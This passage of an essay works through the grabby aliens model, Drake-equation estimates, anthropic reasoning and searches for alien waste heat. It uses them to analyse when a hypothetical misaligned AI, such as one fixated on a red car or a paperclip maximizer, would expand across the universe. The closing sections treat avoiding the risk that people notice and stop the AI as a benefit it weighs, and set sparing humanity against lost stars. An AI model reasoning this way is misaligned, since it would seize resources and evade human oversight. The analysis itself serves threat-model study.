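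The speed of expansion hardly affects the contact date. If every civilization in the simulation expanded at half the speed, they would be half as far apart but the pattern would otherwise be the same, so neighbours would meet just as soon. The contact date depends mostly on *n*. When *n* is high, civilizations arise within a short period, so none gets a long head start, and the small gaps between them close quickly.

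The contact date assumes that the civilization expands. An AI that stayed at home would wait a little over twice as long, because the aliens would have to cover the whole distance. In the slower scenario, the quartiles for their arrival would be roughly 1 billion and a little under 5 billion years. The accelerating expansion of space would lengthen the longer waits further. Expanding therefore makes contact happen sooner but farther from home. After 490 million years at half the speed of light, the frontier would be about 250 million light-years away.

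### Why a fast frontier arrives with little warning

Hanson raised an obvious problem for the model in his blog post *Why We Can't See Grabby Aliens*. If grabby aliens hold about 40% of the universe, the sky should be full of them, and most of their territories would look far larger than the full Moon.

His answer depends on how fast civilizations expand. If a civilization starts *D* light-years away and expands at a fraction *s* of the speed of light, its earliest light reaches us after *D* years and its frontier after *D*/*s* years. We can therefore see it coming for *D* × (1/*s* − 1) years, which is very short if *s* is close to 1.

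This also means that anyone looking at an empty sky is a biased observer. If civilizations started evenly across space, a share *s*³ of those whose light could have reached us by now would already have arrived themselves, and we wouldn't be here to look. We could only see the others. The next table gives this share for several speeds, and the warning time for a civilization that starts a billion light-years away. Both columns ignore the expansion of space.

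| Expansion speed (share of light speed) | Share of civilizations that would be visible but not yet here | Warning from a billion light-years away |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 9 billion years |
| 50% | 87.5% | 1 billion years |
| 75% | 58% | 330 million years |
| 90% | 27% | 110 million years |
| 99% | 3% | 10 million years |

Our empty sky would be very surprising if aliens expanded slowly, but it is what we should expect if they expand at nearly the speed of light. Hanson and colleagues find that speeds below about a third of light speed fit the evidence badly, and conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half of light speed. Even half doesn't fit comfortably, because in their simulation of that scenario, at least three-quarters of new civilizations can already see another one when they start. Their meeting times include these civilizations, so one that starts under an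 empty sky like ours would probably wait longer to meet another.

A network of outposts could detect faint signs of aliens that a telescope at an AI's home would miss. It wouldn't otherwise give the home earlier warning. An outpost near the aliens would see them sooner, but its message home would travel no faster than the aliens' own light.

The inference about speed assumes that expanding civilizations look different from empty space. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions this assumption. Hanson and colleagues accept that the differences might be too subtle for us to have noticed, in which case we can't infer the civilizations' speed from what we see. They suggest that astronomers could look for the borders of alien territory, which would appear as faint circular arcs.

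### How rare quiet neighbours would be

Most civilizations might never expand. Hanson and colleagues assume that grabby civilizations develop from quiet ones, and that one in every *R* quiet civilizations becomes grabby within about ten million years. Since the model gives the number of grabby civilizations, *R* determines how many quiet ones there are.

For *n* = 6 and expansion at the speed of light, there would have to be more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for every grabby one for us to expect that even one other civilization has ever existed in our galaxy. For us to expect one that is active now, the ratio would have to exceed 10 million, assuming that quiet civilizations last a million years. At half the speed of light, the first threshold is eight times lower and the second is four times lower.

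A high ratio of quiet to expanding civilizations would mean that civilizations like ours almost never expand, whether because they die out or for some other reason. Anyone who thinks our descendants have a decent chance of expanding into space should therefore expect the galaxy to be empty of other civilizations. In that case, an AI expanding for defence would be more likely to first meet an expanding civilization from a distant galaxy than a quiet one a few thousand light-years away.

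### Whether the steps were hard

Hanson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that some hard steps had happened. Mills and colleagues have since published one. They accept that the usual candidates look like hard steps at first sight. Life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens* each seem to have originated once, at fairly even intervals averaging 0.84 billion years.

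But Mills and colleagues propose that Earth's environment set the timing. If the planet's early surface couldn't support complex cells or animals, these had to wait until conditions changed, and each might then have evolved fairly reliably. Humans would appear late in Earth's habitable period because the conditions that suit them came late. They say they haven't falsified the hard-steps model, only offered a testable alternative. The question remains open. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), for example, traces the case for rare intelligence back to Carter and presents the account by Mills and colleagues as an alternative with no hard steps.

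If they are right, human earliness is much less puzzling, and there is much less need for a deadline to explain it. But this wouldn't make aliens less of a threat. Without hard steps, advanced life would probably be more common, and some of it would have had billions of years to expand. The model's date for contact would be unreliable, though, because it depends on a steep power law.

### Whether small stars can host life

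The earliness puzzle also weakens if planets around red dwarfs, the smallest and longest-lived stars, can't support life. These planets may lose their atmospheres, be hit by violent flares, and be tidally locked, with one side always facing the star. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) reports that if the hard-steps model is true, we would be unlikely to find ourselves around a yellow star unless tidally locked planets are uninhabitable.

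Hanson and colleagues think it is too restrictive to assume that life must follow Earth's path. Many planets seem to be covered in oceans, where most of these problems matter less. They add that the puzzle would remain unless small stars were almost entirely unsuitable.

If small stars are ruled out, our earliness is only a weak puzzle. Being in the first 11% of a distribution happens by chance about one time in nine, and few people would infer a universe full of aliens from that. The argument from earliness is strong only if planets commonly stay habitable for much longer than the Sun will last.

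### Whether our date is a random sample

The estimate of *k*, and so of the contact date, assumes that we are typical of some group. *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox* (Barta 2023) argues that this undermines the whole model. It takes Hanson's reasoning to rely on the self-sampling assumption, which says that you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in some group, called a reference class. We would be improbable in a universe full of red-dwarf civilizations, so Hanson introduces a deadline that stops them from arising. But grabby civilizations would fill most of the universe, so the great majority of observers should belong to them, and our not being grabby aliens is then just as improbable as our not living around a red dwarf.

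Barta considers several ways out and finds a problem with each. One could reject the self-sampling assumption, but then our early date needs no explanation and we lose the argument for grabby aliens. One could restrict the reference class to civilizations that arise independently on planets, but he sees no good reason to stop there, since restricting it to planets around yellow suns would make the puzzle disappear. Or one could suppose that grabby civilizations contain no observers, perhaps because they consist of automated probes or unconscious machines. If their territories are instead sparsely populated, Barta replies that even a tiny population spread over so much space would outnumber everyone else.

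The restricted reference class is easier to defend than Barta suggests. The model concerns the dates when civilizations arise, and a civilization knows whether it arose independently or inside someone else's territory, so it makes sense to compare our origin date with other origin dates. But Barta is right that we don't have to choose this class, and the estimated contact date depends on the choice. If we arose much earlier than most civilizations, contact is further in the future than the model's estimate.

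Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* reworks the calculations to deal with this problem. It compares results under self-sampling, the self-indication assumption (which favours hypotheses in which more observers like us exist), and an approach based on how we should act rather than what we should believe. In a discussion of the forum version, one contributor suggests that planets around long-lived stars might have smaller or slower biospheres than Earth. We would then no longer look so early, which would weaken the case for many aliens under self-sampling but change little under the other two approaches.

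### Whether everyone moves at the same speed

Hanson and colleagues assume that all expanding civilizations spread at the same speed. They argue that many local decisions tend to average out, and that competition pushes everyone towards the limits of physics. They compare a frontier to a plane, whose speed relative to the air depends on its engines and drag. A civilization stops to use local resources, builds more ships and moves on, so its frontier doesn't slow down in expanding space the way a thrown object would.

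In the simulation, two civilizations that start at the same time always meet in the middle, but an AI from Earth might expand more slowly than the aliens. If both started at the same time, with the aliens expanding at 80% of the speed of light and the AI at 20%, they would meet only a fifth of the way from the AI's home to the aliens'. Any protection the AI gets from distance would shrink accordingly.

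A commenter on Hanson's blog post *An Adventure* raised a more basic objection to the speed estimate. An empty sky is evidence for fast aliens, but it is also evidence that there are no aliens or that none of them expand, and the commenter saw no reason to prefer the first explanation. The objection is correct if the sky is the only evidence. The high speed follows only if one already believes in grabby civilizations because of the earliness argument, so any weakness in that argument also weakens the speed estimate.

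The long waits are also the least reliable part of the results. Hanson and colleagues found that a simple power law is a poor match for their more detailed formula for the appearance of life when humanity is one of the first civilizations to arise, unless *n* is very high or planets last a long time. These cases give the latest contact dates and the largest territories.

### Models without the power law

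The physicist S. Jay Olson was working on the same question before Hanson. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), he calculated how much of an expanding universe such civilizations would fill, using a formula that cosmologists had developed for bubbles of a new phase of matter spreading through space. The share of space that nobody has reached by time *t* is

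*g*(*t*) = exp[−∫ *f*(*t*′) × *V*(*t*′, *t*) d*t*′],

where *f*(*t*′) is the rate at which civilizations appeared at an earlier time *t*′, and *V*(*t*′, *t*) is the volume that one of them would have covered since. The formula works because a place stays empty only if no civilization started close enough and early enough to reach it.

Olson's framework allows for civilizations that expand at different speeds, for delays between reaching a place and transforming it, and for how turning matter into radiation affects the universe. Like Hanson, he estimates expansion speed from the fact that we see no alien civilizations, and the overall rate at which they appear from when we appeared. He lets the appearance rate follow a more complicated curve than a power law, so his version doesn't depend on hard steps. But in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015), he notes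 that his modelling is also consistent with there being no expanding civilizations.

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, strips the problem down further. David Kipping, an astronomer, thinks that Hanson's use of hard steps gives critics an easy target, so he assumes that each galaxy has the same small chance per year of producing an expanding "infection", such as a wave of self-replicating probes. No infections can start before a cut-off date. In his main case, this is 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, the time it took Earth to produce us. He then works out how rare infections would have to be for half of the universe to remain untouched today:

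| Speed | Earliest start after the Big Bang | Origins needed to fill half the universe by now |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 1 per 240,000 galaxies |
| 10% of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 per million galaxies |
| Close to light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 per billion galaxies |

Even slow probes would fill the universe, and very few galaxies would need to launch them. Kipping doesn't assume that regions the probes have reached look any different from other regions, so his scenarios with slow probes are consistent with our seeing no sign of aliens.

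At high expansion speeds, a constant origin rate requires fewer civilizations than Hanson's steep power law to hold the same territory, partly because many of them start early and have billions of years to spread. Under the power law, nearly all civilizations are recent, so many more are needed.

Kipping's model doesn't give a contact date, and he warns against extending it into the far future, when star formation will decline, but a modest extension of a billion years is still informative. If half of the universe is already full, his formula, with standard values for the expansion of space, gives about a one-in-five chance that a wave will reach any particular untouched galaxy in that time. This figure is about the same for slow and fast waves, and it is close to Hanson's slower scenario, where roughly a quarter of civilizations that stayed at home would have visitors within a billion years.

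The agreement depends on assuming the universe is about half full. If only one part in a thousand is full, the same formula lowers the chance to well under one in a thousand. Kipping shows that, under the self-sampling assumption, our existence in an untouched region is little evidence of the true share, since we could only have arisen in such a region. Under the self-indication assumption, the most favoured share is about 63%, because this balances a high rate of new civilizations against the space left for them. Olson (2020) similarly finds that self-indication favours a higher appearance rate, up to a limit set by when we exist in cosmic history.

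## How likely it is that any aliens exist within reach

The grabby aliens model estimates when we would meet expanding alien civilizations, if they exist. Anyone who doesn't accept humanity's early appearance as evidence that they exist has to judge from the apparently empty sky, what scientists know about the origin of life, and the fact that we exist.

### The Drake equation

In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake broke the question into seven parts:

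*N* = *R* × *f*₁ × *n* × *f*₂ × *f*₃ × *f*₄ × *L*

*N* is the number of civilizations in the Milky Way that we could detect today. *R* is the number of stars that form each year, *f*₁ is the share of stars with planets, and *n* is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. *f*₂ is the share of habitable planets where life begins, *f*₃ is the share of those where intelligence evolves, and *f*₄ is the share of intelligent species that become detectable. *L* is the number of years they stay detectable.

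People usually estimate the number of civilizations in the galaxy by choosing one number for each factor in the Drake equation and multiplying. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) collected dozens of published estimates, which run from 0.0003 to 100 million. Almost two-thirds are above 100. If we expect 100 civilizations, and each star has the same small, independent chance of hosting one, the chance of an empty galaxy is e⁻¹⁰⁰, about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Someone who believed such an estimate would need a drastic explanation for the silence, for example that civilizations hide or destroy themselves. The explanation would have to hold almost without exception, because the puzzle would remain even if 99% of civilizations destroyed themselves.

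Sandberg and colleagues blame the use of a single number for each factor, and they show why with a toy example. Suppose the chance of a civilization arising at a star is the product of nine factors, and all we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the middle values, 0.1 each, gives one in a billion, or 100 civilizations among 100 billion stars. But when they repeatedly drew all nine factors at random, the galaxy had no civilizations 21.45% of the time. The average is still 100 because a few draws give very large numbers of civilizations, but in half of the draws we should expect fewer than nine.

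Schreiber (2025), in *Alien civilizations may be far rarer than hoped study suggests*, reports that Manuel Scherf and Helmut Lammer of the Austrian Academy of Sciences put the nearest technological civilization in the Milky Way at about 33,000 light-years away, partly because planets need active plate tectonics to regulate carbon dioxide. They estimate that it would need to have lasted at least 280,000 years to exist at the same time as us. This distance estimate doesn't tell us how confident to be that such a civilization exists.

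### Multiplying whole distributions

Sandberg and colleagues replace each number in the Drake equation with a distribution. In one version, they pick a published estimate for each factor at random, multiply them, and repeat many times. This gives a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

The other way is to judge how uncertain the science is. For most factors, they treat every power of ten within some range as equally likely. The range for *L*, for example, is 100 to 10 billion years. The exception is the share of planets where life begins, which they write as 1 − e^(−λ*Vt*), where λ is how often life starts in a given volume of suitable material, *V* is the volume of that material, and *t* is the time available. The time is uncertain by a factor of about a thousand. The volume is uncertain by at least 20 powers of ten, since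 life might need a thin film of chemicals near a source of heat. The rate could be uncertain by far more, because the chance of assembling a complicated molecule at random falls exponentially with its size. For λ*Vt*, they use a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten and a middle value of one origin of life per planet, which they chose to favour aliens.

The average number of civilizations per galaxy is then 27 million, but the median is only 0.32. There is a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

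The 38% depends heavily on that standard deviation. With the other factors at their middle values, our galaxy would hold about 3,000 civilizations if life began on every habitable planet. For the rest of the observable universe to be empty, life would have to begin on fewer than one planet in about 30 trillion. That is 13 or 14 powers of ten below the middle value, only about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 10 powers of ten instead of 50, the chance of being alone in the observable universe would fall to roughly one in ten. Sandberg and colleagues would answer that nobody knows enough about the origin of life to justify the narrower range, and they are probably right for now. If chemists showed how life starts, the estimate could change a great deal.

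### Learning from the empty sky

None of this has yet used the fact that astronomers have found nobody. Sandberg and colleagues add it with Bayes' rule, which lowers the probability of each scenario in proportion to how badly it predicted the silence. The result depends on which failure to find aliens one counts:

| What nobody has found | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
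|---|---|---|
| (before looking) | 52% | 38% |
| Civilizations at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| Any civilization within 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| Galaxy-wide engineering in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Settlement of our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The failure to detect signals barely changes the estimate, because astronomers have checked few stars, and with limited sensitivity. Seeing no sign of settlement lowers it much more, since one long-lived civilization could have filled the galaxy many times over. But the last row assumes that civilizations do spread and that we would notice. If there is a real chance that aliens settle quietly, or that interstellar travel is impossible, the right figure lies between the first row and the last.

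The lack of any sign of aliens mainly makes life look rarer, and gives little reason to think that civilizations are short-lived. In the settlement case, the median estimate of the share of planets with life drops by a factor of 10³⁷, while the median estimate of a civilization's lifetime stays at about a million years. Any civilizations that do exist may therefore be long-lived, which is the kind a defender would have to worry about.

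### Reasoning from our own existence

Sandberg and colleagues draw no conclusion from our existence. Others think it is evidence about how common life is, but disagree about how to use it.

The **self-sampling assumption**, which Barta's objection depended on, is that you should reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist in your reference class. The **self-indication assumption** is that you should instead include all the observers who might have existed, which in practice means multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers like you that it implies.

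If the universe is enormous, someone just like us would exist whether civilizations arise around one star in 10²⁰ or one in 10³⁰. Self-sampling therefore leaves the probabilities of the two rates unchanged if the reference class contains only observers in exactly our situation. Broader classes can give other answers, as in Hanson's argument from earliness. Self-indication multiplies the odds in favor of the higher rate by 10¹⁰, because that rate implies 10¹⁰ times as many people like us. Someone who started out 99.9999% sure of the lower rate would end up 99.99% sure of the higher one.

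Self-indication could make a person nearly certain about the number of aliens without any astronomical observations. This seems wrong, and many philosophers consider it a reason to reject self-indication.

### Finnveden's estimate

In 2019 Lukas Finnveden worked out what self-indication implies given that we see no aliens. Let *f* be the share of Earth-like planets that ever produce a civilization that expands between galaxies. Finnveden calculated that about 1.74 × 10¹⁶ planets, a number we call *K*, were close enough and formed early enough for such a civilization to have reached the Milky Way by now at 80% of the speed of light. The chance that none of these planets produced one is (1 − *f*)^*K*, or approximately e^(−*Kf*).

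Self-indication multiplies this by *f*, since the number of observers like us grows in proportion to it. (This holds if the share of civilizations that go on to expand stays fixed.) When every power of ten is about equally likely beforehand, each value of *f* gets a weight of

*f* × e^(−*Kf*),

which is largest when *f* = 1/*K*, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. At that value, we should expect exactly one expanding civilization to have reached us already. Self-indication thus pushes the density of aliens up until the empty sky starts to push back.

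This explains why the starting assumptions matter so little. Finnveden deliberately biased his assumptions against aliens by supposing that life typically begins on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰, yet the result hardly changed when he raised this to one origin of life per planet. The wide uncertainty that makes an empty universe plausible for Sandberg and colleagues makes a crowded one more likely here, because self-indication raises the probability of crowded scenarios even if they start with only a little.

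Finnveden then simulated the expansion. He scattered about 100,000 points through a sphere holding some 400 billion galaxies, let civilizations arise at random over time, and spread each one outward at 80% of the speed of light. He compared their arrival times with those of probes leaving Earth now. On average, aliens would have colonized 95% of the reachable universe before the probes arrived.

Without the probes, aliens would eventually have reached 64% of the 5% that the probes would find empty, and the other 36% would have stayed empty forever. The 64% figure ranges from 49% to 81% under different assumptions about planets and travel speeds. At his median value of *f*, Earth's share is only 0.5%. The average is higher because scenarios with fewer aliens leave much more to Earth. Only an eighth of the reachable universe is close enough to help defend something at home, and on these figures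 aliens would already hold much of that too.

The 95% also applies only if expansion is possible and reasonably common. Self-indication gives more weight to scenarios with many civilizations like ours, whether or not they ever expand. It gives the most weight to those in which nearly every suitable planet produces a civilization and none of them leaves home, since these contain many observers and still leave the sky empty. Even a small initial probability that nobody expands would grow to outweigh every other possibility. Finnveden therefore excluded such scenarios by assuming that at least one civilization in 10,000 expands. The assumption is sensible for his purpose, since he reasoned that if expansion is practically impossible, our choices can't affect distant galaxies anyway.

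### Why the sky can look empty

Most of the reachable universe is so far away that we see it as it was long ago. Light from a galaxy now 8 billion light-years away left it about 6 billion years ago, so if a civilization there began to expand 5 billion years ago, we could not see it yet. A probe launched from Earth at 80% of the speed of light would need more than 10 billion years to get there, and the aliens could keep spreading during that time.

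Nearer civilizations are less of a puzzle than they seem because, as Hanson described, a fast-expanding frontier gives little warning before it arrives. Finnveden checked whether his result would change if we could see every expanding civilization. It didn't change noticeably for civilizations expanding at 80% of the speed of light, but at half the speed of light it fell from 64% to 56%.

### What searches have excluded

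Astronomers search for alien engineering by looking for waste heat. Thermodynamics requires a civilization that collects starlight to get rid of the energy as heat, which would make a star or a galaxy glow in the infrared. Astronomers call the collectors a Dyson sphere, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, though the term covers any large swarm of orbiting machines.

A 2015 survey of about 100,000 galaxies could rule out only civilizations that take more than half of a galaxy's starlight, or in many cases more than 80%, because ordinary dust glows in the infrared just as waste heat would. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) lowered the limit to between 1.7% and 2.9% for a sample of about 20,000 galaxies. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) object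 that these figures are upper limits for a typical galaxy, and that the survey discarded galaxies with bright dust or active black holes, where waste heat would be hardest to recognize.

Their own method models each galaxy separately, fitting its stars, gas, dust and central black hole to measurements in 24 bands from ultraviolet to infrared. A swarm should dim the starlight and return the same energy as heat, which dust alone can't fully imitate. To test the method, they added artificial swarms of different sizes to the data. In galaxies with little star formation, they could detect swarms that took 4–5% of the light. They found no sign of a swarm in any of the 129 nearby galaxies they studied, and conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies host swarms that take a quarter of the starlight. This is close to the 2.3% given by the rule of thumb that finding nothing in *n*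 tries caps the true rate at about 3/*n*.

The 129 galaxies are hardly separate tests for grabby aliens, though. An expanding civilization fills all the galaxies around it, so colonized galaxies come in huge clusters, and nearly all the galaxies near us are in the same uncolonized region as us. The survey is much better evidence against civilizations that fill one galaxy and stop. Olson calculated in 2020 that under self-indication, even a survey of the whole sky that found nothing would lower the estimated rate of new civilizations only by roughly a factor of ten, and much of the universe could still be colonized already.

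The best search for Dyson swarms in the Milky Way is Project Hephaistos, which found seven candidate stars. The signal from one of them turned out to come from a distant galaxy behind the star. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) calculates that if all seven are false alarms, at most 6.7 in 10 million stars have a detectable swarm. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so it could still contain tens of thousands of detectable swarms. The limit also applies only to swarms that exist now. If swarms don't last, nearly every star could have had one in the past.

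All of these searches could also be targeting the wrong temperature. Computers waste less energy when they run cold, so a civilization trying to compute as much as possible over billions of years might give off its heat at much longer wavelengths. *Slysh haloes* (2026) argues that such heat would come from large, cold structures around stars, in a range between those covered by the warm infrared surveys and by an earlier search for entire galaxies hidden behind cold screens. None of these methods would detect aliens who expanded without visibly changing anything.

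### What others would claim without us

A 2025 series of posts, which begins with *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, is about how much of the universe other civilizations would take if humanity never expanded. In the series, the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is the idea that they would take most of it. A later post estimates that others would eventually claim 64% of humanity's potential territory based on Finnveden's work, or 84% based on the Center on Long-Term Risk's model.

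The 64% and 84% are probabilities weighted using evidential decision theory, which treats your choice as evidence about what your exact copies elsewhere will choose. Crowded universes contain more copies, so they get more weight. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of your own action, and it puts most weight on universes with few aliens, where our descendants could take the most. On that basis, the series finds the hypothesis mostly incorrect. An AI that cared only about one red car might have no interest in what its copies achieve, so the 64% and 84% are a poor guide to what it should believe.

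### Credences by method

The final table compares the chances that other civilizations exist. Its last column covers only the observable universe because aliens beyond it, though they probably exist if space is infinite, could never reach us. Sandberg and colleagues give no figures for the reachable universe, which has about 1/22 of the observable universe's volume. Their distributions are so wide that the smaller volume changes the chances by only a percentage point or two, so the figures marked with an asterisk are estimates from their results.

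| Method | In our galaxy | In the reachable universe | In the observable universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published Drake estimates, recombined | 70% | nearly 90%* | 90% |
| Sandberg and colleagues, before looking at the sky | 48% | about 61%* | 62% |
| Sandberg and colleagues, given no settlement here | 0.4% | about 13%* | 15% |
| Grabby aliens model | very low | near certain | near certain |
| Self-indication, if some civilizations expand | very low | near certain, holding most of it | near certain |
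| Self-indication, if almost none expand | high | near certain, but staying at home | near certain |

Toby Ord's view is closest to the third row. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes him as thinking it more likely that we are alone in the region we can affect, though he considers the alternative quite plausible.

Someone who mostly agrees with Ord can still assign a sizeable probability to aliens being within reach. If you give the third row a 90% chance of being right and divide the other 10% between the grabby model and self-indication with expansion, that probability is about 22%. Nearly half of it comes from those last two methods.

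## Whether a distant and uncertain contact is a reason to expand now

The AI with the red car could accept that hostile aliens may exist and still not be in a hurry. Its probes could leave this year, in a century or in ten million years. The inequality *p* × *r* × *V* > *c* covers only whether expansion is worthwhile at all. Starting now is better than starting *D* years from now only if

*p* × Δ*r* × e^(−δ*T*) × *V* > *s*.

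Here *T* is the number of years until contact, and δ is the yearly rate at which the AI discounts the future. Δ*r* is the protection the AI loses by starting late, and *s* is the benefit of the delay, such as a lower risk that people notice and stop it. Holding many galaxies might protect the car very well, but Δ*r* includes only the protection lost by delaying.

### Discounting

An agent that discounts the future gives less weight to later outcomes. At a constant rate δ, an outcome *T* years away gets e^(−δ*T*) times the weight it would get today. The next table applies this to the range of meeting times that Hanson and colleagues estimate.

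| Yearly discount rate | Contact in 200 million years | Contact in 1 billion years | Contact in 2 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | practically zero | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1 in a million | practically zero | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1 in 100 million | 14% | 0.005% | practically zero |
| 1 in a billion | 82% | 37% | 14% |
| none | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If an AI discounts the future at 1% a year, the weight of a threat a billion years away is 1 divided by a number with more than four million digits. Even an attack a thousand years away would keep less than a hundredth of a percent of its weight, so the AI would have no reason to look beyond the nearest stars.

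Nobody knows whether a very capable AI would discount the future at all. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, notes that utilitarians usually think it wrong to discount moral goods, though he doubts they can stick to this if their actions might affect infinitely many people. An AI that wants the car to be red forever, and counts every year equally, is no better off if contact is far away, because nearly all of the car's future comes after the aliens arrive, whenever that is.

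Even a perfectly patient AI has to consider other threats to the car. If fires, accidents and copies that drift from the original goal together have a one-in-a-million chance of ruining it each year, its chance of surviving for a billion years is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so it would almost certainly be gone before aliens could repaint it. For the alien threat to matter, the AI has to keep all other risks combined to about one in a billion per year. But it doesn't need to be sure that it can do this. If it sees a 1% chance of removing the other dangers almost completely, the alien threat keeps about 1% of its weight. Discounting can therefore defeat the case for defensive expansion only if the AI is impatient or nearly certain to fail for some other reason.

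### What a century of delay costs

Suppose that an AI from Earth and an alien civilization are 2 billion light-years apart, in a space that doesn't expand, and that each spreads at half the speed of light. If they start at the same time, they meet in the middle after 2 billion years, and each holds everything within a billion light-years of home in that direction.

Now let the AI start 100 years late. The aliens cover 50 light-years before it moves, and the two sides then split the remaining distance equally. The border ends up 25 light-years closer to the AI's home. More generally, if the AI expands at speed *u* and the aliens at speed *w*, a delay of *D* years moves the border by

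*D* × *uw*/(*u* + *w*).

Even if both sides travel at the speed of light, a century's delay moves the border between them by only 50 light-years. Cosmic expansion doesn't change this result, provided that both sides keep up their speed and distances are measured as they are today.

If similar neighbours surround the AI, its territory is a sphere with a radius of a billion light-years, and the delay shortens that radius by 25 light-years. The AI loses 3 × 25 / 1,000,000,000 of the volume, or about one part in 13 million. At the density Ord uses, 0.0009 galaxies per cube a million light-years on a side, the full territory holds about 3.8 million galaxies.

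| Delay | Border moves by | Share of territory lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 25 light-years | 0.0000075% | 0.3 |
| 10,000 years | 2,500 light-years | 0.00075% | 28 |
| 1 million years | 250,000 light-years | 0.075% | 2,800 |
| 100 million years | 25 million light-years | 7% | 280,000 |

Delay loses more territory when neighbours are nearer. In the slower of Hanson's two scenarios, 1% of civilizations first meet another within 19 million years. If every neighbour were that close, the AI's territory would have a radius of about 9.5 million light-years, and a century's delay would reduce that territory by one part in 130,000. This loss is a hundred times larger than the previous estimate but still small.

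### Shares and absolute amounts

Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Losing three-tenths of a galaxy to a century's delay would therefore mean losing between 15 billion and 1.5 trillion stars. Whether an AI should care about that loss depends on what it wants the stars for.

The AI that wants to keep its car red values galaxies only for protecting the car, and each further galaxy adds less protection than the one before. In the earlier worked example, the first thousand star systems provided half of the possible protection. If protection follows the same curve here, losing a ten-millionth of 3.8 million galaxies lowers the car's chance of staying red by less than one part in 10²⁵.

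A much more generous assumption is that protection grows in proportion to territory, from certain defeat with none to certain safety with the full territory. If hostile aliens come, the century's delay then lowers the car's chances by one part in 13 million. Combining the different estimates of how common aliens are gave roughly a 22% chance that any exist within reach. Even if all of them are hostile and expanding, the AI's expected loss from the delay is about one 60-millionth of *V*.

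Protection may not be proportional to territory, and whoever holds more may win outright. Even then, if the aliens could have started at any time within a window of a billion years, a delay of 100 years changes the winner only if they started in one particular century, which has a probability of one in ten million.

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible values the last galaxy as much as the first. If leaving the Solar System to humanity for a century delayed its expansion by a century, it would lose at least 15 billion stars to spare one, so it wouldn't wait unless it cared a great deal about people. For the AI with the car, those 15 billion stars are worth a 60-millionth of what it cares about, so even a fairly weak concern for humanity would outweigh them.

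The share does matter to the paperclip AI when weighed against a risk to the whole project. If a century of preparation would raise its chance of success by more than one part in 13 million, it should spend the century preparing.

### Galaxies that slip out of reach

Cosmic expansion puts more territory out of reach every year, even if there are no aliens. Bostrom estimated how many potential human lives this kind of delay forgoes. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, holds 10¹³ stars, and that advanced machines could get 10⁴² computer operations per second from each. If a human brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, every century of delay forgoes about 10³⁸ simulated human lives, or about 10²⁹ for every second. With only biological people, the figure is still more than ten trillion lives per second.

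Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety is much more important than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so reducing the risk of never colonizing by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, likewise rejects a "grand strategy of haste", because the relative loss each year is only about one part in five billion. He later calculated that waiting a million years forfeits about 0.02% of the reachable universe, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. The percentages are nearly the same for probes at any speed above 2% of the speed of light.

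A century's delay loses about one part in 50 million of the reachable universe to cosmic expansion, a smaller share than an alien neighbour would take of the AI's territory. The absolute loss, about 300 galaxies, is much larger, because a region surrounded by aliens holds millions of galaxies, compared with some 20 billion in the whole reachable universe. Aliens therefore reduce the number of galaxies that an AI with unlimited ambitions loses by delaying, since they would have taken most of the distant ones anyway. Bostrom restricts his estimate to the local supercluster partly because the larger the region, the less certain it is that nobody else will have colonized it first.

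A defender loses nothing when galaxies pass out of reach. These galaxies lie at the edge of the reachable universe, twice as far away as the most distant useful outpost. Ord points out that the limit works in both directions, so once a galaxy is out of our reach, no attacker setting out from it after that can reach us. In about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group will remain within reach. After that, no civilization from outside the group could arrive, even at the speed of light.

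Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argue in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that if a civilization's goals require its parts to stay in contact, it gains little from colonizing beyond the largest cluster that gravity will hold together. Outposts further away might still slow down an attacker before cosmic expansion isolates them, so this argument doesn't rule out defensive expansion.

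### The case for hurrying

Armstrong and Sandberg make the strongest case against a defender holding back. They imagine civilizations that would happily leave the universe empty but fear what others might do with it. Each knows that the others reason the same way, and that measures one side considers defensive will look like an attack to the other. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that "any risk is always minimised by grabbing the universe first", and suggest that a civilization could station unobtrusive police probes everywhere without using the territory.

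Their argument depends on expansion requiring little energy, and the estimate that it would take a few hours of the Sun's output supports this. Aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there might reduce the energy by another factor of a hundred or a thousand. They consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of the design. If intergalactic space held ten times as many large dust grains as they assume, travel beyond the Local Group would become difficult.

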